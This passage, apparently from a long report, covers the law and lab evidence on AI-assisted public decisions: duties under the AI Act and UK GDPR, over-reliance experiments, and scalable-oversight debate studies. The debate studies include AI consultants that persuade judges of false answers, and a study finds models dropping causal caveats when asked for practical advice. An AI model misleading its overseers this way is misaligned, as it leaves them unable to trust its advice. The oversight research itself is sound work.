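Lazar wants the value judgements behind public decisions on the public record so that people can object to them. The council could therefore publish one statement of reasons before the chatbot answers any questions. The chatbot could then explain the statement in whatever way suits the reader and link to the relevant passage, and the council could keep a copy of its replies. Writing the statement may be difficult, since thirty councillors can vote for the same motion for different reasons. But people could at least see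 the disagreement, which a fluent chatbot reply might conceal.

### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act gives officials more information than it gives affected people. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since training does not prevent the bias, but officials should find output easier to check if they can interpret it.

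Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask the organisation that made a decision to explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists migration and access to essential services among the Annex III uses. The Mill Street resident probably has no such right, because Annex III does not include sorting comments about a road. An asylum applicant might have one, but Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task. A provider could describe a tool that summarises interviews as preparatory, even though the summary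 affects what a caseworker notices.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), these rules will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

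The date for Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, does not list the article among the changes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not yet in force apply from 2 August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them. On that reading, people already have the right to an explanation. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so an authority could argue that it has no practical effect before December 2027.

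UK data protection law offers its strongest safeguards when people play little part in a decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions about individuals that an organisation makes from personal data without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because the article does not apply when an official is meaningfully involved, a benefit claimant who is refused automatically can have clearer rights than one refused by an official who has read a program's summary.

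An older duty in English public law also covers the Mill Street council. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. Courts usually let the authority decide how much to inquire, unless its choice is unreasonable. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, why they were relevant or how good they were.

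The duty may be stricter when a decision threatens someone's liberty. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a case suggesting that the Home Secretary must inquire more thoroughly before some decisions to detain migrants. Lawyers have also begun to apply public law to AI, for example in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

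The Mill Street official probably does not have to read all 4,000 comments, since officials have long relied on summaries. But in an afternoon he could read a sample, or search for comments from people who depend on the road. If the interface records which comments he opened, that record will be evidence of the council's inquiry, or evidence for its opponents if he opened none.

The law may change. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector. The project's definition covers decisions made "using" AI, so it is wider than Article 22C.

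### Reasons for US regulations drafted with AI

US agencies must give reasons when they make regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments, and they can strike down a rule that it has not rationally explained. They judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers offer later.

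The law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies now use AI to write regulations but do not say which ones (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). AI-generated text can pass undetected, so people who want to challenge an agency's improper use of AI do not know which rules it affected. The "presumption of regularity" also makes challenges harder, because courts assume that officials did their work properly unless a challenger has good evidence that they did not.

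Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rules. Contractors and interest groups have long supplied agencies with text, so using AI is not in itself a defect. The legal question is whether the agency considered the evidence. If an AI summary leaves out a comment from a carers' group and the final rule doesn't answer it, the group can use the public record to show the omission without knowing how the agency worked. But if a language model writes a fluent answer to every comment, and no official reads the comments or the answers, the record will look complete although the agency considered nothing.

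In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects AI to produce better-looking justifications but not better decisions if agencies' incentives stay the same. He was replying to Nick Caputo, an AI governance scholar who is more optimistic about AI in the bureaucracy. Broughel would hold agencies accountable for the outcomes of their rules. That would help when people can measure the outcomes and agree on which ones they want, but it would not show why an agency chose one goal over another.

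Agencies have their own reasons to keep better records. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions involving AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A general notice that an agency used AI would do little to reduce this risk if staff used it for every draft. Agencies would benefit more from recording who read which comments, which options officials rejected, and why.

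### Human review as a safeguard and an exemption

Like Article 22C, Article 50 of the AI Act demands less from an authority once a person has reviewed the AI's output. It requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists this among the duties that now apply. But an organisation need not disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If Mill Street were in the EU, the official could publish his page without a label, however little of it he had rewritten.

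US federal policy requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) explains that agencies must assess such a system's effects, train staff, and let affected people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

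The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has decided that several of its tools do not meet this definition, because its staff do not fully rely on the tools' output. One is a system of border towers that detects people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents. According to DHS, the AI only signals that something is there. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

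DHS has a reasonable case for part of this process. An agent who receives an alert can look at the image and see within seconds whether it shows a person or a cow, without having to trust the AI. But this check does not show that the agent would have looked there without the alert, and being stopped by armed officers can itself affect someone's rights. The argument from human review is even weaker for ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map potential targets for deportation, because agents cannot confirm that someone is a suitable target by glancing at an image. DHS could support its position by measuring how often staff reject wrong output (the rate r0 in the formula for team accuracy), since that rate cannot be inferred from a person making the final decision.

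Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because they rely on people to correct the errors and biases of algorithms, which most research suggests people cannot do reliably. A reviewer therefore makes a flawed tool look safe, and the vendors and policymakers behind it face less accountability when it harms someone. Danaher also objected that people cannot meaningfully review a system nobody can interpret, and that citizens and courts must defer to specialists if only specialists can interpret it.

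Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review and approve the plan. If the system is very accurate, real errors may be too rare to test the oversight, so agencies might have to plant some. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges US states to ask whether they should use AI at all before deciding how.

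Oversight rules look better when we consider that, without them, authorities might use the same tools with nobody able to stop them. Even a reviewer who lowers average accuracy can be worth having if the review prevents a few disastrous decisions. Appeals need a person too, because the Mill Street resident's account of her carer's visits has no effect unless someone has the time and authority to act on it. Article 14 also places duties on the company that designs a system, so if officials cannot interpret or reverse its output, a regulator can hold the company responsible instead of the officials.

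This is a good defence of rules that require effective review and make authorities measure it. It does not justify dropping impact assessments, notices or appeals because a reviewer is present. If reviewers often miss errors, these protections become more important, since an affected person who knows the basis of a decision may notice a mistake the reviewer missed.

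## Laboratory experiments: how confidence, explanations and sources change reliance

Designers cannot tell just by looking at a screen whether adding an explanation, a confidence label or a link to an AI adviser's answer will help users catch errors. Experimenters test this by giving different groups the same questions and AI advice, and changing one feature of the screen. Because they know the right answers, and often choose which advice will be wrong, they can measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

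Many of these experiments use a design called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person and made a yes-or-no prediction. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and decided again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved them. Participants also had to prove that they had read the explanation by picking out the features the AI had highlighted, which an official with one afternoon for the Mill Street summary would not have to do.

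### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The results were converted to standard deviations to pool tasks scored in different ways. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, those working with AI did slightly better than either alone, though there were too few of these experiments to rule out chance.

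The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

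The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which composes text and images. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The estimate also rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI check more, so some extraction errors probably remain.

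The 2024 analysis found that showing an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained its advice. Explanations could produce this gain without helping people spot errors. When an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise the person's accuracy, even a persuasive explanation that nobody checks.

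### Explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

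On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. In most cases they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, where an explanation helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of them could see its mistakes without help.

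Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their accuracy did not improve, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. If the adviser gave the Mill Street official the best case against its own traffic forecast, he might likewise trust the forecast less and still have no better one.

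Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make errors easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 731 people across five experiments to find the way out of mazes. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

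In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. It reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are slow to solve by eye. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce it, because following the words takes about as much effort as solving the maze. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. These results fit the rule that people check when checking is worth the effort.

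In these mazes, every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path, whereas a language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer. The result therefore applies to explanations that expose errors, which many explanations don't do. If the Mill Street adviser draws its forecast on a map that shows lorries using a footpath, the official can reject the forecast at a glance, but he has nothing to check if the adviser only writes that the displaced traffic will be "modest".

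### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways to do this: asking people to decide first, making them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and showing it only if they pressed a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most participants received advice from a simulated AI, which misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

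When the AI was wrong and its advice appeared immediately with an explanation, people chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the three slower designs, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People who had no AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

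Accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same over all the meals, at 57% with the slower designs and 56% without them. The team-accuracy formula implies that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, so people had become more sceptical of good advice too. If they reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong on one meal in a hundred, the slower designs would lower their accuracy by almost five percentage points. Such designs therefore suit decisions in which the AI is often wrong, or in which following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

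Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort. An authority that requires staff to make their own decision first should expect complaints, but those complaints would not show that the step is useless.

An AI's answer can still anchor people who have already made a first decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate from a tissue image, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. In a statistical model of 560 observations, the final estimate rose by 0.55 points for each point on the expert's own estimate and by 0.44 for each point on the AI's. An AI estimate 20 points higher would therefore have raised the same expert's final estimate by about nine points. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether it would improve their own or make it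 worse, although such a move is sensible when the second opinion is as good as one's own. An authority that records first decisions can at least measure this effect on its own staff.

AI advice also discourages people from leaving a question open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants said they did not know in about 35% of cases without AI advice and in 1% with it. Paying participants for correct answers raised the 1% to 7% and made them more willing to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. This matters for public bodies because the best decision available can be to collect more data, such as another month of traffic counts. An interface that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves that option out.

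### How the AI words its doubts

People react strongly to small differences in how an AI expresses confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often they would rely on answers with different openings.

| Opening of the answer | Share who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
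| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) is a multiple of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the exact values are uncertain. Still, reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean much the same thing. If a language model chooses between them arbitrarily, the choice changes how much users rely on the answer without giving them any information about its accuracy.

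Expressions of doubt can improve decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to a language model's answers. When those answers expressed uncertainty, people followed fewer wrong ones and were right more often. The effect was clearest when the model expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title. Such phrases help only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, because users who see them on every answer can't tell which ones to check.

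Language models have some of the information they need to do this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read its explanations. The model's internal confidence matched its accuracy much better than the readers' confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by believing the model too often. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A three-page summary of the Mill Street comments may therefore seem more reliable than a half-page one with the same mistakes.

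Some phrases are hard to interpret even for a careful reader. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI told people whether someone in an image was "more likely" to be over or under 21. The phrase could mean a probability of 51% or 95%, and the researchers concluded that people may not treat it as evidence of a known strength. They propose testing numerical probabilities instead. For the Mill Street traffic forecast, "between 200 and 500 extra cars a day" would give councillors more information than "likely to increase".

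In these experiments the researchers controlled the wording, but in ordinary use it depends on what the user asks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) showed this with four models from major developers, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. The models read about statistical relationships too weak to establish a cause, such as a link between a firm's use of AI and its results. They warned that the evidence did not show cause and effect in 91.7% to 100% of replies when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice.

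Suppose crashes fell on six streets that other cities had closed to through traffic. If an official asks an AI adviser whether this proves that closures prevent crashes, it will probably mention that crashes may have been falling everywhere. If he asks for a recommendation to put before the council, which is the kind of practical advice officials usually want, it may leave that warning out. Okumura found that adding one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the warnings in 71.4% to 100% of cases. A city could build that request into the interface so that officials do not have to remember it. However, all six of Okumura's scenarios concerned the use of AI in organisations, and Okumura tested only what the models wrote, not whether officials would act on the restored warnings.

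### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a language model's answers, which were right for half of the questions. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table applies the team-accuracy formula to these results to show how people would do with a more accurate AI if they behaved the same way.

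| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 74% |

Explanations again increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted answers with nothing added more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong by themselves. The model's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed. An official may be in the same position when an adviser repeats a common assumption about who uses Mill Street.

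The best design depends on the AI's accuracy. At these acceptance rates, people do best with sources alone if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they do better with an explanation as well, because the extra right answers they accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. But in every row of the table, people reviewing a 90% accurate AI would do much worse than the AI alone.

Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Those checks may explain much of the benefit, since people shown a wrong answer with sources but no explanation spent about half a minute longer on the question than people shown a wrong answer with neither. When the AI was wrong, sources also raised average confidence in final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to documents that do not support the answer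 could raise confidence without helping readers who open them find the error.

Explanations and sources also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with both, 26% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 65% when it came with neither. In a public consultation, a follow-up question may be the only way to discover an omission, so an interface that satisfies the official too early could do harm even if every link works.

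People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In the wrong answer about Brazil, they read that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned these at random, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the effect. The finding still suggests that software could help officials by comparing the numbers in a summary with the underlying data and marking the sentences that don't match, so that officials don't have to notice the contradictions themselves.

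### Who follows wrong advice

Public officials differ from online participants in training and responsibility, and a few experiments have tested people closer to an official's position. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

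The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by looking at the aircraft. When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. But cadets were hardly better than the public at accepting right advice. They kept a wrong answer despite it in 44.4% of their easier rounds with an AI, compared with 45.1% for the public.

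Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, and the adjustment for practice scores may not entirely remove the effect of this difference in skill.

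The on-screen description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that testing was unfinished. The public changed about 11.5% in both cases. The cadets' response would be sensible outside the laboratory, but it could not help them here because the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be wrong under either description. A label such as "extensively tested" can therefore mislead the users who pay most attention to it, unless someone makes sure that it is true.

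*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, they were, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. In both experiments, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

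The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly guided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the same officials might have answered differently a few years earlier, and their answers might change again once the scandal fades. Selective adherence is hard to detect from averages, because a caseworker who accepts 90% of all advice may still reject most of the advice that favours one group.

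### When the user has to ask the questions

In most of these experiments, participants received a finished answer to a question someone else had written, whereas chatbot users have to describe the problem themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written accounts of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and how urgently to seek help. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever methods they normally would, such as a search engine.

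When the models received the full accounts directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who talked to the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than the control group. Many had left out details that the model needed. Others received a correct suggestion among several and did not recognise it. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask for missing details more often. But the experiment shows that a model's score on complete questions is a poor guide to how well the public will do with it.

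A city could make this mistake by testing the Mill Street adviser on questions written by its own traffic engineers. The resident might ask only, "Can my carer still get here?" The right reply depends on where she lives, which way the carer comes, and whether the closure exempts carers. If the chatbot answers without asking about these details, its reply may be accurate for most residents and wrong for her. The city would have to watch residents use the chatbot and check what they believed afterwards to discover this.

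### From short tasks to public institutions

Experimenters usually include many wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. The AI erred on 16% to 35% of the questions in Bansal and colleagues' tasks, 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of Kim and colleagues' factual questions. When errors are rare, people tend to check less and miss a larger share of them. The 48% over-reliance rate for Buçinca and colleagues' slower designs is therefore not a good estimate for an office whose adviser errs once in a hundred cases, where the rate could be much higher.

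The participants also differ from people who use AI at work. Online workers earn a few dollars for a session of 15 or 20 minutes, on a subject that may be new to them. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they gained less from AI than other participants did. A caseworker knows the subject and may lose her job over a serious error, but she has a backlog, and after a thousand correct recommendations she may have stopped reading the explanations. A single session cannot show whether a confidence label still affects her after six months, or whether she can still do the work without the AI.

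A laboratory task also ends when one person gives an answer. Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, criticises research on AI-assisted decisions for focusing on the individual and the system and overlooking the setting in which people decide. In the Mill Street case, a colleague may catch the official's mistake before the vote, or the councillors may give the mistake more weight because they read it under his name. The city could not learn which is more likely from an experiment on the official's screen alone.

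Participants in these experiments are also the ones harmed by their own errors, if anyone is. Someone who follows a wrong path in a maze loses at most a 50-cent bonus, whereas an official's errors mostly harm other people.

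## Laboratory experiments: judging an AI that knows more than the user

Most participants in the experiments above could have found the right answer themselves with enough time, for example by solving the maze. The Mill Street official cannot check the traffic forecast this way because he does not know how to make one. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors do. They have tested several formats that might help, mostly on questions with known answers, so they can check whether people end up believing the right answer.

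### Four formats

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI, on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one system told an official that a road closure would add only 50 cars a day to a neighbouring street, its opponent could win by showing that this figure leaves out delivery vans.

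In a consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters make it defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case, in which an adviser sounds equally convincing whether it is right or wrong (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a consultancy in which the judge was misled. The claim that men had been less likely than women to protect themselves against the coronavirus was true, but the consultant had to argue that it was false, and cited two studies. The judge asked how large the studies were, and the consultant gave figures. The judge then asked whether they allowed for cultural and regional differences, and the consultant said they did. These questions were sensible, but they only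 produced more support for the wrong answer, and the judge decided that the claim was false.

In a critique, which is simpler than a debate, a second AI reads the adviser's answer and points out problems. Legibility training changes the adviser itself by rewarding it for solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

### One debate, round by round

Another transcript from Rahman and colleagues is about the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19. Fact-checkers had labelled it false. The judge also thought it false, with a confidence of 53 out of 100. Both debaters ran on GPT-4o.

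In the first round, debater A argued that the claim was true. It cited a British study in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29% of female donors. Debater B replied that men may produce more antibodies at first, but women keep theirs for longer. The judge asked A whether its studies measured initial or lasting levels.

In the second round, A answered that they measured initial levels and that the claim was only about those. B argued that the claim implied lasting levels. The judge asked B whether its own studies had any limitations.

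In the third round, A repeated its figures and called B's point irrelevant. B argued that "often have" suggests a lasting condition but did not answer the question about limitations. The judge wrote that B had tried to change the subject, and switched to "true" with a confidence of 78.

The judge's move from the right answer to the wrong one was understandable. B had conceded the fact that mattered on A's reading of the claim, and the debate had shifted to what the claim meant. The format did not require B to answer the judge's question. Judges in this study moved towards the truth more often than away from it, but a debate can fail if the debater with the right answer argues badly. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, 46% of the judges' errors occurred when the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

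### Hidden texts in the early experiments

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the interface highlighted to confirm they were word for word. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were equally accurate in both formats.

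Khan and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of task, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. But much of this success may come from hiding the text from the judges. If the decisive sentence is on page 12, the debater with the right answer can quote it, and the opponent cannot hide it. The advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges mathematics, programming and logic problems and hid nothing from them. Debate brought smaller gains over consultancy, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

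These results are still useful to a council, because the 4,000 comments on Mill Street are in effect a text hidden from every councillor. An AI that had to argue against the closure and could search all the comments would have a reason to find and quote the 12 about carers that the summary omitted. Software could confirm that the quotations were genuine. But quotations can't settle whether the traffic forecast is right.

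### Debate without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on questions outside their expertise without hiding a text from them. They analysed the answers of 507 people recruited online to questions on ten technical topics, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers kept the numbers of participants who were right and wrong roughly equal.

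Participants then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and stated their confidence. On supersonic aircraft, they decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Next they read three rounds of argument, with each turn limited to 100 words, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the arguments, playing either both debaters or the single consultant.

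| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement and consultancy did not. Yet 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 people had guessed, they would have got 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

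The changes of mind are stronger evidence. After consultancy, people corrected 41% of their wrong answers but abandoned 44% of their right ones. After debate, they corrected 35% and abandoned only 11%. Average confidence also rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68. An official who questions a single persuasive adviser may therefore become more certain without being better informed.

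Among participants who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% with debate, but most still chose the false statement. A weakness of the study is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts in the ten fields checked them.

### Contested claims and better advisers

Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 because many people have strong views on them. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half sceptical of it, and ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

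Sceptics gained about seven points from debate, as much as the other judges did. They also gained five points from consultancy, so debate had no clear advantage for them. Judges with mainstream views became less accurate with a consultant, mainly because they abandoned right answers. They did this in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. As in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers.

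How consultancy compares with debate depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Across all judges, final decisions were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% of sessions where it argued for the wrong one. These percentages can serve as r1 and r0 in the team-accuracy formula. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would match the 70% accuracy of debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and would reach 79% if it was right 90% of the time.

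Debate therefore makes most sense when an authority has a specific reason to distrust its adviser, such as a supplier with an interest in the answer or a type of question the adviser often gets wrong. On routine questions that a well-tested adviser usually gets right, a debate always adds a skilled argument for a wrong answer.

### Several judges instead of one

A single judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a weak safeguard, but several judges together might be a stronger one. Carro and colleagues sorted the answers of 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised this to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups, so the value of weighting is uncertain. Still, people who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of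 the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample.

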